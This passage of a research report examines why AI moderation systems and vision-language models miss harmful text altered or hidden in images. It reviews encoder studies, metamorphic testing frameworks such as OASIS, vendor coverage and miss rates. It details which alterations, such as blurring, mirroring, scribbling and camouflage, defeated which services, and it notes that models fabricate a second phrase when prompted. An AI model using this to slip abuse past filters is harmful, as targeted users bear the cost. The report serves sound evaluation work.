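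Qu and colleagues blame the vision encoder, based on three checks of CLIP. They first turned each picture into a single CLIP vector and plotted the vectors. Pictures of the same scene landed close together regardless of the message hidden in them. The pictures' vectors were also more similar to those for descriptions of the scene than to those for the hidden words. Finally, the researchers estimated which image patches CLIP linked to a given word. This picked out the right areas for "truck" and "red bricks" but not for a hidden misogynist symbol.

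This is good evidence about CLIP, which several of the open models use, but weaker evidence about GPT-4o and Gemini, because outsiders can't inspect their encoders. Also, a single vector for a whole picture shows only what dominates the encoder's output, and fainter information could remain in the vectors for individual patches.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, looked for that fainter information in Qwen3.5-9B, a newer open model. They generated 500 pairs of pictures that differed only in whether they hid text, then trained a simple classifier on the encoder's patch vectors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored at least 0.956 at detecting text. It scored much lower at identifying the character, with at most 0.718 for ten Chinese characters and 0.612 for ten Latin letters.

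So the encoder detects that something is there but keeps only weak information about what is written. Part of the difficulty is locating the writing. When Peng and colleagues gave the classifier only the vectors that lay along the strokes of the character, its score rose to 0.774.

They also tested why fine detail gets in the way. Using real pictures from a moderation system, they removed the fine detail but kept the number of vectors the same, and the model's transcription score rose from 29.2 to 67.0 out of 100. Changing only the contrast helped much less, so the texture of the scene seems to mask the letters.

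İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, found the same effect with two layers of ordinary lettering. Each of their 300 images contained one phrase in soft shading and another in thin, sharp outlines on top of it. Ten people read the shaded phrase correctly 96.3% of the time. None of six models from mid-2026 read it correctly more than 1% of the time, even when the researchers told them in the prompt that there were two phrases and to ignore the outlines. When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, the same models read 94% to 100% of the shaded phrases.

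The study used a single typeface and mostly each company's smaller, cheaper models. When the models failed, they usually transcribed the outlined phrase correctly, and many made up a second phrase when the prompt asked for one. This is the study's most worrying finding for moderation, because a platform would receive a fluent transcript with no sign that anything was missing.

### Memes that are harmless in each half

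Some memes are harmful only when the words and picture are combined. Suppose someone writes "Time to take out the rubbish" across a photograph of refugees. A text classifier receives a sentence about a chore, and an image classifier receives a photograph of a group of people. Perfect OCR would not help, because the insult depends on both. The sniper with the caption "Vote from the rooftops" works similarly.

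Here the model has to work out what the words refer to in the picture, whereas in SmuggleBench's legible images the words would be harmful on their own and the model has to notice them.

Researchers have had a standard test for this since 2020, when Kiela and colleagues published the Hateful Memes dataset. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a newer test of harmful images that may look innocent, explains that the dataset includes harmless look-alikes that force a model to use both the image and the text. For the refugee meme, one look-alike might put the same sentence over a photograph of bin bags, and another might keep the picture of the refugees but change the sentence to "Welcome to your new home".

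The look-alikes reveal when a model relies on only the words or only the picture. A model that uses only the words must give the refugee meme and the bin-bag meme the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. A model that uses only the picture makes the same kind of mistake with the two photographs of refugees. Without the look-alikes, a model could score well by learning that certain phrases or groups of people often appear in hateful memes.

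A model can also fail at both reading and reasoning on the same picture. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes AI-generated hate images whose meaning may depend on the scene, symbols and lettering together. Image generators sometimes misspell or distort the lettering, which may hide part of the meaning from a moderation system. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) describes sets of pictures that are harmless individually but harmful together, much like the former Facebook moderator's example of a slur spelt out over a series of images.

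### What tests of newer models show

The models that Qu and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and those in SmuggleBench date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are much better at simple visual tasks but still make more mistakes with pictures than with text.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. An AI judge classified 73% of all wrong answers as visual perception errors, and a second AI judge classified 72% that way.

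Misread text can account for only a small part of that 73%. Misjudged positions and directions make up 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects 23%, which leaves 19% for all other perception errors, including misread text. Still, reading text in images was among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for the models.

More reasoning did little to help. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model got four versions of a question right on four tries each. A higher reasoning setting raised this score by an average of 5.7 points for reading text in images, compared with 28.5 points for following strict written instructions. Extra reasoning lets a model check its logic but not recover letters that its encoder has lost.

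Models can also misinterpret what they see. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about pictures rather than reading, attributes 53% of failures by 24 models to perception and 41% to wrong inferences from what was visible.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested reading more directly. Three people had independently answered each of its 2,876 questions correctly. On questions about the content of text, the best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 45.3% correctly in at least one of three tries. In one example, four leading models read the made-up word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. OCR software that turns "VEICHLES" into "VEHICLES" makes the same kind of error.

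Peng and colleagues collected 1,076 images, mostly profile photographs, from a working moderation system. The automated reviewer had missed web addresses, contact details or slogans in these images that people could read. Six people who transcribed the text scored 98.6 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3.

The same three models did even worse on HC-Bench, where Peng and colleagues report scores between 1.8 and 5.4 out of 100. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) explains that HC-Bench hides words and objects in natural-looking scenes.

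GPT-6 Astra's results vary enormously with the choice of test.

| Test (October and November 2026) | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions, with and without pictures (Kelly and colleagues) | 90.8% correct, on a quarter of the questions | 96.8% correct on one try |
| Content of text in pictures (Su and colleagues) | All three annotators correct | 45.3% correct within three tries |
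| Text missed by a moderation system (Peng and colleagues) | 98.6 out of 100 | 8.3 out of 100 |

All three tests are weighted towards hard cases. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Su and colleagues removed questions that were easy for models and let people zoom in on the pictures. Peng and colleagues started from known failures. None of the scores estimates how often a current model would miss harmful text in ordinary uploads. But the last score shows that a model can outscore people on simple questions and still fail to read writing that people read almost effortlessly.

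That score may already be out of date. On the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra got all four versions of a question right on all four tries 73.9% of the time. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2%, but Peng and colleagues did not test it on hidden text.

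## How generated images are used to test moderation software

Every image in SmuggleBench needed a checked transcript and three people to confirm that it was legible. That is manageable for 1,700 images but not for millions. Testing 100,000 harmful sentences with 21 kinds of alteration would require 2.1 million images, and labelling them would take 17,500 hours if three people spent ten seconds each on every image. Generating the images from sentences already known to be harmful avoids most of this work, because each image takes its label from its sentence.

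### Testing without an answer key

In software engineering, a test oracle is a way of checking whether a program's output is right. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) pointed out in *Metamorphic Testing* that testers often don't have one. For example, if a program computes the shortest route through a large road network, nobody can easily confirm the answer. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives 34 km in one direction and 31 km in the other, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the right distance.

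A rule like this, for how a program's output should behave when its input changes in a given way, is called a metamorphic relation. It can expose errors but can't prove that a program is correct, because the program might give the same wrong answer twice. The relation also has to be true for the case being tested. On a map with one-way streets, the two distances can differ without any mistake, and the test would raise a false alarm.

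For moderation, the relation is that a harmful sentence should still count as harmful when someone draws it as a legible picture:

**verdict on the altered picture = verdict on the typed sentence**

Testers use the same approach on language models. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, applied 36 relations to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 without human-labelled data. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) concludes that false alarms are unavoidable. In their work on typed text, Wang and colleagues cite research in which 44% of automatically generated language tests were false alarms because the alteration had changed the meaning or broken the grammar.

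### One sentence through the procedure

OASIS is the testing framework for which Wang and colleagues collected the 5,000 social media images described earlier. They published it in August 2023 and illustrated it with a harmless placeholder, "This is a toxic sentence". If the placeholder were a real threat, the test would run as follows:

1. The tester submits the typed sentence. If the system judges it safe, the tester discards it. Suppose the system flags it.
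2. A program draws the sentence as a picture and applies one alteration. If the alteration reverses the word order, the picture reads "sentence toxic a is This".
3. The tester submits the picture.
4. If the system flags the picture, the relation holds. If it returns "safe", the tester records a miss.

The program then repeats steps 2 to 4 with the other 20 alterations. Wang and colleagues used one alteration per picture in the main test, which keeps the text readable and shows which alteration caused a miss. They tested combinations separately. The tester needs only the system's verdict, so the method works on commercial services whose inner workings are secret. Anyone can repeat it when a company updates its product.

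However, the procedure both turns the typed sentence into a picture and alters it. A service that never reads text in pictures would miss the reversed sentence, but it would also miss the same sentence in large black letters. The tester would need an unaltered picture of each sentence to separate the two effects. OASIS has a partial substitute, because a service that caught nearly every picture with one kind of alteration must be able to read text in pictures.

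For *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generated more than 4,500 posts in which a key word was hidden in an image, and also showed the models the same text in black on white. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model, recognised all the words in plain print but only 0.6% of those formed by the arrangement of a scene, so the camouflage caused the failure. Another model, Janus-Pro, recognised only 49.3% of the plain words. Without the plain versions, a tester might have blamed all of Janus-Pro's failures on the camouflage.

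### Where the 21 alterations come from

Wang and colleagues wanted alterations that preserve the meaning, that real users might make, and that a tester can define clearly. They took these alterations from the 240 harmful, deliberately altered images in their social media sample. They sorted them into three levels, depending on whether a user makes the change while typing the characters, while arranging the words, or after turning the text into a picture.

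| Level | Types of alteration | What they mainly disrupt | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character (5 types) | Unusual font, colour or size; lines through the text; individually rotated letters | Finding and recognising letters | 10.1% |
| Paragraph (7 types) | Text in a circle, in a column, from right to left or on alternating sides; overlapping words; large letters built from small words; a message buried in harmless text | Separating the letters, reading them in order and picking out the message | 19.5% |
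| Picture (9 types) | Scribbling, blurring, cropping, mirroring, rotation, distortion, watermarks, animation, harmless pictures placed alongside | Locating the text and recovering its shape | 85.0% |

Scribbling appeared in 46.3% of the images. The shares for all 21 types of alteration add up to 114.6% because some users combined several in one image.

Seven of the 21 types, including circular text and animation, each appeared in only one of the 240 images (0.4%), so a third of the test covers types that the annotators saw once. These types still matter, because people who want to evade a filter can switch to whatever works. But a simple average over all 21 types poorly reflects what users were posting in 2023. It gives scribbling less than 5% of the weight, although scribbling made up about 40% of the alterations the annotators recorded.

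### The seeds and the filter

The original sentences, or seeds, come from six existing datasets, one in English and one in Chinese for each of abuse, spam and pornography. The largest contains 60,000 Chinese spam messages from the shopping site Taobao, and the smallest contains 537 sexual text messages in English. Together they hold about 100,000 entries, but the published test seems to have used far fewer. Every miss rate that Wang and colleagues report is an even whole-number percentage, as one would expect if they tested 50 pictures for each combination of alteration and kind of harm. With 50 pictures, a measured miss rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

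Step 1 of the procedure removes seeds that the system does not flag. This is reasonable if the aim is to study alterations. A system that passes a typed spam message may have no rule against it, so its verdict on a scribbled version would not show the effect of scribbling. But the filter also excludes the system's mistakes on unaltered seeds from the final score.

Wang and colleagues report how many seeds the filter removed for MTTM, their framework for typed text, but not for OASIS. In the MTTM work, they tested two Chinese services on the same 1,515 abusive sentences. The table shows the results after they replaced some of the characters with look-alikes. The last column assumes that if a service missed a sentence in its plain form, it would also miss the altered version.

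| Service (published February 2023) | Sentences flagged when plain | Reported miss rate on altered seeds | Estimated miss rate on all 1,515 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 985 (65%) | 28.0% | 53% |
| Huawei | 598 (39%) | 75.9% | 90% |

The last column is the relevant one for a platform that wants to know how much altered abuse would get through, and its results are much worse for both services. Because of the filter, each service was also tested on a different set of sentences. For a weak service, the filter keeps only the seeds that were easiest for it to recognise, which may make its test easier than a stronger competitor's.

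### Can people read the pictures?

The relation holds only if the altered picture still conveys the harmful message. To check this, Wang and colleagues generated ten pictures with each alteration, 210 in all, and recruited 20 people who knew both English and Chinese to rate them. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average rating was 4.46 for the statement that the picture was harmful and 4.05 for the statement that real users might make the alteration. Agreement between the raters was high, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

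The scores are good overall, but Wang and colleagues don't break them down by type of alteration. If every picture with one type of alteration had received the lowest possible score, the other 20 types would have needed an average of only 4.63 to produce the same overall average. Up to two types could have been completely illegible and the overall average could still have been the same.

The raters also judged harmfulness, which is not quite the same as legibility. Someone who can make out one obscene word may strongly agree that a picture is harmful without being able to read the sentence. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later study, reported separate scores for harmfulness and recognisability. Its altered audio clips averaged 4.91 for harmfulness and 4.29 for recognisability.

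Mirrored text is the most doubtful case because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, people may have to flip the picture to read it. If "legible" means readable as displayed, mirrored text is not legible to most people, and missing it is not a fault in the software. If "legible" means that an interested reader can recover the message with a little effort, mirrored text qualifies. Some users evidently expect their readers to make that effort, since 7.5% of the 240 altered images were mirrored.

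The better definition depends on the harm. An advertisement for illegal goods can succeed if a few determined buyers flip the picture, but a slur meant to hurt anyone scrolling past is much less effective when mirrored. OASIS lists mirrored text separately, so readers who prefer the stricter definition can ignore that row.

Asking people to write down the words would be a more direct check. SmuggleBench's legibility check comes closer to this than the OASIS ratings do. In the camouflage study with the plain-print pictures, four people who knew the images contained hidden words each searched 300 posts. They found between 95.75% and 98.25% of the words, depending on the kind of camouflage.

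People do less well when they don't know there is anything to find. In the same study, another 114 people judged whether posts were harmful without being warned about hidden words. They were right 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the kind of camouflage and whether they used a phone or a computer. Even these figures may be too high, because each person saw only six posts, all of them harmful, and someone who answered "harmful" every time would have scored 100%.

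### What the miss rate leaves out

The main score in OASIS has the same flaw. Wang and colleagues call it the error finding rate:

**miss rate = harmful test pictures passed as safe ÷ all harmful test pictures × 100%**

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 harmful sentences and 1,000 harmless ones, all with the same scribbles. System A misses 200 of the harmful pictures (a 20% miss rate) and wrongly flags 20 of the harmless ones (a 2% false-positive rate). System B flags everything, so its miss rate is 0% and its false-positive rate is 100%. System B would come first in a ranking by miss rate, even though no platform could use it. The seed filter doesn't help, because System B also flags every typed sentence, so the filter keeps every seed.

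A classifier could plausibly learn to treat scribbled or blurred writing as a sign of harmful content. It would then catch many of the harmful test images without recognizing the words, but it would also flag a student's scribbled lecture notes.

A second metamorphic relation, that a harmless sentence should remain harmless when drawn as a picture, would expose this. The tester would put "Have a nice day" through the same 21 alterations and count how often the system flagged it. This would have taken little extra work, because two of the six datasets already contain harmless material. The Chinese pornography dataset, for instance, comes from a collection that also has 55,516 ordinary paragraphs from novels.

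Wang and colleagues checked that the five commercial services worked on ordinary harmful images. They collected 150 hateful, pornographic and advertising images from the internet, and the services detected 97.8% of them on average. But these images were all harmful too, so the check can't show whether the services flag harmless images too often. The 97.8% figure also needs explaining, because Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) report exactly the same figure in *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion*, for experiments several months earlier on five services that included Amazon instead of Microsoft.

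Some newer tests include harmless material. Li and colleagues report a false-positive rate when they compare prompts on SmuggleBench. In their audio study, Wang and colleagues included altered harmless clips when they tested a retrained model, and the false-positive rate rose for several alterations. They also warn that some alterations could make a harmless recording seem harmful to the software.

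### Related tests for typed text, mixed media and audio

OASIS belongs to a family of four frameworks that apply metamorphic testing to moderation.

| Framework | What it alters | Where the alterations come from | Headline miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTTM (February 2023) | Typed text, in 11 ways | 2,000 messages, 121 of them harmful and deliberately altered | Up to 83.9% for Google's Perspective API and 91.2% for research models |
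| DUO (May 2023) | Messages split between pictures, text and sound | The researchers' own design | Up to 100% for commercial services and 94.1% for research models |
| OASIS (August 2023) | Pictures of text, in 21 ways | 5,000 images, 240 of them harmful and deliberately altered | Up to 100% for both |
| MTAM (2025) | Speech recordings, in 14 ways | 2,000 audio clips | Averages of 16.7% to 51.1% for five commercial services |

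MTTM is the simplest to interpret because both the seed and the altered version are typed text, so a miss must come from the alteration and not from a failure to read an image. The most common alteration in its sample was replacing a word with one that sounds the same, found in 36.4% of the altered messages. This kind of testing is also fast because each altered sentence needs only one query. Two established methods that query the model repeatedly to find a successful alteration took about 73 and 605 times as long.

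DUO, the tool in the semantic fusion study, tests moderation software with messages like the refugee meme, in which neither half is harmful alone. It starts from a pattern such as "[group] are [insult]" and replaces one half with a photograph found by image search, leaving the other half as text. In videos, it can also turn part of the message into speech. Wang and colleagues made 600 word pairs for such patterns in English and Chinese.

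DUO's labels are less reliable than those in OASIS because a picture doesn't always mean the same as the word it replaces. For example, when the image search returned a charming cartoon, some raters no longer found the result offensive. DUO's average harmfulness score was 4.19 for the English cases and 4.29 for the Chinese ones, slightly below the 4.46 for OASIS.

MTAM, the framework in the audio study, changes features such as pitch, speed and echo. Its headline figures look much lower than those of the other three frameworks, partly because they are averages, while the others are the worst results for any alteration. Wang and colleagues introduce the MTAM figures with "up to" in the abstract, but correctly describe them as averages in the results section. For single alterations, MTAM's miss rate reached 100% at two of the five services. The other frameworks' "up to" figures don't show how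 a service handles the remaining alterations.

Wenxuan Wang is first author on all four papers, and the frameworks use the same seed filter, five-point human ratings and miss-rate formula. A weakness in any of these would affect all four frameworks, so they do not independently confirm one another.

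## What commercial services cover and what they missed

A moderation service may pass a picture containing a hateful slogan because it failed to read the words. It may also have worked as described, because the company never offered to check pictures for hate. The difference matters to buyers because better OCR can fix a reading failure but can't add a missing category.

### What the companies offer to check

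OpenAI's moderation guide listed 13 categories of harm in November 2026. Six apply to images: sexual content, two categories of violence and three of self-harm. The other seven, marked "Text only", cover hate, harassment, advice on committing crimes, and sexual content involving minors. If a platform sends an image with no accompanying text, the service returns a score of 0 for all seven.

The threat in the park photograph fits best under threatening harassment, which is one of the text-only categories, so it would score 0 there even in large black letters. The violence category accepts images and might flag the words, but OpenAI defines it as content that "depicts" death, violence or injury, which fits a photograph of an assault better than a written threat. Sending the caption with the picture would not help, because only the caption, "Nice day out", would be scored for harassment.

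A score of 0 in a text-only category does not show that a picture is harmless, because the service did not check the picture for that category. A field in the service's response lists which types of input each score applies to, so a developer can tell which categories were checked. The overall yes-or-no result does not include this information, so a platform that uses only that result will miss it.

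When OpenAI launched the model, it announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that it was working to extend image support to more categories. Almost two years later, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) described the same model with the same seven text-only categories.

A platform can work around the gap by running its own OCR and submitting the transcript as typed text. All 13 categories then apply, but the transcript is subject to the OCR errors described earlier. The classifier also makes mistakes on text it receives intact. OpenAI gives each category a score that combines results across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Sexual content scored 0.950, hate 0.790 and threatening harassment 0.637, the lowest of the 13. Rare categories tend to score lower on this measure, so the difference may exaggerate how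 much harder threats are to recognise. The document reports these scores for text but has none for images.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety includes a multimodal service that analyzes images and can read the text in them. Developers must turn optical character recognition (OCR) on or off in each request. When OCR is on, the service extracts the text and judges it together with the image and any accompanying text. It covers four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft limits how much text the service will read and how it handles animated images, so a buyer should compare those limits with what its users post.

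In December 2025, Microsoft still labelled the multimodal service a preview and offered it only in some regions. Paying customers could send it 10 requests a second by default, compared with 100 for the separate text and image services, so a large platform might have to choose which pictures to send. Microsoft had trained and tested the models on eight languages, including English, Chinese and Spanish, and warned that quality might vary in others.

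Google's best-known image service, SafeSearch, has no category for abusive language. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy content. A newer product, Model Armor, screens what people send to AI applications and what the applications reply, with categories that include hate speech and harassment. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, it inspects "visual content and text within images". Google added image screening as a preview on 25 June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*.

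Model Armor, which was built for chatbots, does not support requests that combine text and an image, so it could not check the photograph of the sniper together with a typed caption such as "Vote from the rooftops". Google Cloud also advises customers to start the hate speech and harassment filters at the setting that flags only near-certain violations. This keeps false positives very low but lets more harmful material through.

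Google also suggests using its general-purpose model, Gemini, for moderation. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* claims "significant advantages" over a moderation API, partly because Gemini can analyse text, images, video and audio. This is a reasonable argument about coverage, since a customer can ask Gemini about any kind of harm, but it does not show how well Gemini reads text in images. In the SmuggleBench test described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 84.5% of the hard images.

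Amazon also uses separate products to moderate pictures and the text in them. *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, lists visual categories such as nudity, weapons-related violence, drugs and hate symbols, but none for hateful words. In 2024, AWS pointed customers to Rekognition Text Detection, which reads text in pictures and compares it with the customer's own list of banned words. Such a list would catch a correctly transcribed slur, but not a threat made of ordinary words, such as "we know where you live".

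Amazon's newer product, Bedrock Guardrails, covers more. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* states that it handles images with or without text in them, and its categories include hate, insults and violence. The violence category explicitly covers threats, so it applies to the park photograph. But the image filter is off by default, and a customer who enables only the text filter gets no protection from harmful images.

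In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025), AWS claims that its filters block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content. This is a best-case figure for all kinds of harmful images, so it doesn't show how often the filters miss harmful text in images.

| Product | Does the company say it reads words in pictures? | Does it check pictures for hate or abuse? |
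|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Not explicitly | No, typed text only |
| Microsoft multimodal service | Yes, with OCR turned on | Yes, for hate |
| Google SafeSearch | No | No |
| Google Model Armor | Yes | Yes, for hate speech and harassment |
| Amazon Rekognition moderation | Through a separate tool | Hate symbols only |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Yes, with the image filter turned on | Yes, for hate and insults |

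A platform could choose the wrong product by accident. Both Google products and both Amazon products accept a JPEG and assess it for harm, but only one from each company would be expected to react to a hateful sentence in the image.

### How five services did in March 2023

Wang and colleagues used OASIS to test services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The companies released the tested versions between March 2022 and February 2023.

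The table shows the miss rates for abusive text with the seven most common types of alteration, which made up 88% of the alterations recorded in the social media sample. The averages cover all 21 types.

| Alteration (March 2023) | Share of the 240 images | Google | Microsoft | Alibaba | Baidu | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribbling | 46.3% | 6% | 18% | 34% | 34% | 12% |
| Reversed reading order | 14.9% | 8% | 4% | 48% | 22% | 26% |
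| Blurring | 14.6% | 90% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotated picture | 7.9% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 100% | 18% |
| Mirrored picture | 7.5% | 100% | 86% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless pictures alongside | 5.4% | 100% | 0% | 72% | 10% | 6% |
| Lines through the text | 3.8% | 78% | 50% | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| **Plain average of all 21** | | **56%** | **48%** | **62%** | **57%** | **41%** |
| **Average weighted by use** | | **35%** | **33%** | **52%** | **48%** | **36%** |

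Every service missed all the test pictures for at least two of the 21 alterations and 4% or fewer for at least one other. Baidu caught every sentence with lines through it, and Tencent missed only 12% of the scribbled ones, which suggests that these services were reading words in pictures by 2023. OASIS included no harmless pictures, so it cannot confirm this.

Blurring and mirroring defeated all five services. Most other failures affected only one or a few services. Baidu missed every rotated picture while Google missed none, and the results were almost reversed when the tester placed harmless pictures alongside the text. For 14 of the 21 alterations, at least one service missed no more than 8% of the pictures. The technology of the time could therefore handle most of these alterations, but no single company had handled them all.

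When Wang and colleagues combined several alterations in one picture, Baidu's miss rate rose to 98% and Alibaba's to 94%. Microsoft's was 68% and Google's 58%. Tencent's was 34%, slightly below its average for single alterations, so combining alterations does not always raise the miss rate.

### Did the misses come from reading or from judging?

Each service had already flagged these sentences as typed text, so its classifier should have flagged them again if the service had transcribed the images perfectly. Most misses should therefore come from errors in reading the text, and a sentence's topic should have little effect on how often it is missed.

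Google's results fit this explanation well. Its miss rates for abusive and pornographic text never differed by more than 10 percentage points for the same alteration, and both averaged 56%. Microsoft's averages were also close, at 48% and 46%.

Tencent missed 71% of the spam pictures, but only 41% of the abusive ones and 42% of the pornographic ones. Alibaba missed 77% of the spam and Baidu 69%. Among rotated pictures, Tencent missed all of the spam but only 18% of the abuse and 18% of the pornography. If Tencent used the same OCR for all three categories, OCR errors alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps a single obscene word is enough to identify abuse, while a system has to read most of the sentence to recognise an advertisement.

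The results include no spam figures for Google or Microsoft. None of the five categories in Google's SafeSearch covers advertisements for illegal goods, so testing it on them would have shown a gap in its categories rather than a failure to detect something it covers.

The same objection applies to Google's results for abuse. Wang and colleagues identify the Google product as SafeSearch, which accepts only images and has no category for abusive text. Yet their procedure began with typed sentences, and for some alterations Google flagged nearly all the abusive pictures. They may have combined Google's OCR with one of its text classifiers, or counted one of SafeSearch's existing categories as a sign of abuse. Because the set-up is unknown, the Google results may not apply to SafeSearch customers.

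The Microsoft column is also out of date, because Wang and colleagues tested an older product, Azure's Image Moderation, and not Azure AI Content Safety, which has a multimodal service with an OCR setting. Amazon's image filter became generally available in March 2025, and Model Armor began screening images in June 2026. The test included none of these newer products, so its results can't show whether they read altered text better.

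### Why the weighted averages are lower

The plain average gives scribbling no more weight than circular text. To estimate how a service would have done on what people were posting, one can weight each miss rate by how often people used that alteration:

**weighted average = sum of (share × miss rate) ÷ sum of shares**

For Google, scribbling adds 46.3 × 6 = 278 to the total, blurring adds 14.6 × 90 = 1,314 and mirroring adds 7.5 × 100 = 750. The total for all 21 alterations is 3,971. Dividing this by 114.6, the sum of the shares, gives about 35%.

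Nearly all of the drop from 56% comes from scribbling. Without scribbling, Google's weighted average is 54%. The lower figure therefore depends heavily on whether Google's 6% miss rate for scribbled text is realistic. OASIS laid a prepared scribble over each sentence, but real users scribble in many ways. If Google missed half of real scribbled posts, its weighted average would be 52%.

Weighting also changes the ranking. Tencent has a clear lead in the plain averages, but the weighted figures for Microsoft, Google and Tencent are 33%, 35% and 36%. Each miss rate is based on only about 50 pictures, so those differences are too small to show which service was best. Alibaba and Baidu remain well behind.

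The weights are also biased, because Wang and colleagues collected images that were online, which excludes any that the platforms had already blocked or removed. If moderation systems in 2023 were good at catching rotated text, for example, rotated text would be rarer in the sample than among the images people tried to post. The weighted average is therefore best read as an estimate for the altered images that were still online.

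### Why the same services caught 97.8% of ordinary harmful images

The 97.8% detection rate on ordinary harmful images means a miss rate of about 2%. The gap between that and the 41% to 62% for altered abusive text seems to show how much the alterations reduce detection.

Besides the alterations, the two tests differ in what makes the pictures harmful. A service can recognise a pornographic photograph from bare skin, without reading anything, but in the OASIS pictures only the words were harmful. The services might therefore have scored 97.8% on photographs and still done badly on an unaltered picture of a sentence.

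The figure is also an average across services and types of harm, so a service could do well on pornography and poorly on hateful images without changing it much. With only 50 images each of hate, pornography and advertising, a service that caught every hateful image in the test could still have a true miss rate of around 6% for hateful images.

OASIS has no results for plain print. Google missed 2% of abusive sentences in an unusual font, Microsoft 4% and Tencent 6%, so these three probably miss few in plain print. Alibaba missed 14% and Baidu 30%, so it is harder to infer how well they handle plain print.

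### Three services in July 2026

The most recent large test of commercial services started from pictures instead of typed sentences. Alecci and colleagues sent about 600,000 requests to OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google SafeSearch. They first submitted each picture unaltered and kept those that the service flagged. They then altered the picture and counted how often the verdict changed to safe:

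**verdict-change rate = flagged pictures that pass after the alteration ÷ all flagged pictures**

Unlike in OASIS, a changed verdict can only come from the alteration, because the starting point is already a picture.

They used seven alterations. Three changed the colours in a fixed way, and the other four added blur or noise at adjustable strength. None required knowing how the services worked.

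Much of the study concerns pictures whose harm does not depend on words. All its comparisons of OpenAI, Amazon and Google used 1,000 pornographic images. OpenAI flagged 91.2% of the unaltered images, Amazon 96.2% and Google 98.5%. One of the three colour changes reversed 44.0% of Amazon's verdicts, 8.1% of OpenAI's and 6.3% of Google's. The other two reversed no more than 4.2% of any service's verdicts.

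As with OASIS, these rates exclude the images that each service missed from the start. If those images stayed unflagged, 46% of all 1,000 images would have passed Amazon's service after the most effective colour change, compared with 16% for OpenAI's and 8% for Google's. OpenAI's service, which is built on a large general-purpose model, was therefore no more robust than Google's on this test. Alecci and colleagues conclude that moving to such models does not by itself make moderation reliable.

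Noise was more damaging. To exclude ruined pictures, the researchers set a minimum structural similarity between each altered picture and the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. At a minimum of 0.6, one type of noise reversed 45.5% of Amazon's verdicts, 31.7% of Google's and 30.4% of OpenAI's. With no minimum, each type of blur or noise eventually reversed at least 86% of OpenAI's verdicts, but some of those pictures may have been unrecognisable.

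A similarity score is a poor substitute for human judges if the harm lies in the words. Small letters occupy few pixels, so a picture can still score as very similar to the original after its text has become illegible. A colour change can also lower the score a lot while leaving every word easy to read.

A second set of 3,010 images, covering sexual content, violence and self-harm, was tested only on OpenAI's service, which flagged 704 of them. Its verdicts on self-harm were the easiest to reverse and those on violence generally the hardest. The most effective colour change reversed 34.7% of the verdicts across the set, about four times the share for the pornographic images. A service's robustness on one type of harm is therefore a weak guide to its robustness on another.

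### What the meme results mean

Only one of the three collections in Alecci and colleagues' study, the Hateful Memes dataset, was designed around words in pictures. They submitted 11,605 unaltered memes from it to OpenAI's service, without transcripts. The service flagged 1,337 of them, or 11.5%.

The researchers did not compare the service's verdicts with the dataset's labels, so their results don't show how many of the 1,337 flagged memes were hateful, or what share of the hateful memes the service missed. That share can't be assumed to be 88.5%, because the dataset deliberately includes many harmless memes, among them the look-alikes described earlier, which a good service should pass.

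Suppose that 3,000 of the memes were hateful. The service then missed between 1,663 of them (55%), if every flag was correct, and all 3,000, if every flag fell on a harmless meme. The 11.5% figure is consistent with any miss rate in that range, and the range would change with a different number of hateful memes. All 1,000 pornographic images were meant to be harmful, so the 8.8% that OpenAI left unflagged is close to an ordinary miss rate.

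OpenAI's documentation lists hate as a text-only category, so a meme sent as an image scores 0 for hate whatever it contains. Any flag on such an image must come from sexual content, violence or self-harm. A meme that insults refugees without showing or mentioning violence should therefore pass even if the service works as documented.

Alecci and colleagues knew about this limit and removed hate, harassment and other unsupported categories from their second collection to avoid penalizing the service for harms it does not check for in images. However, they kept a meme dataset that is mainly about hate. Its results can show how stable the service's other verdicts are on memes, but not how well the service detects hate.

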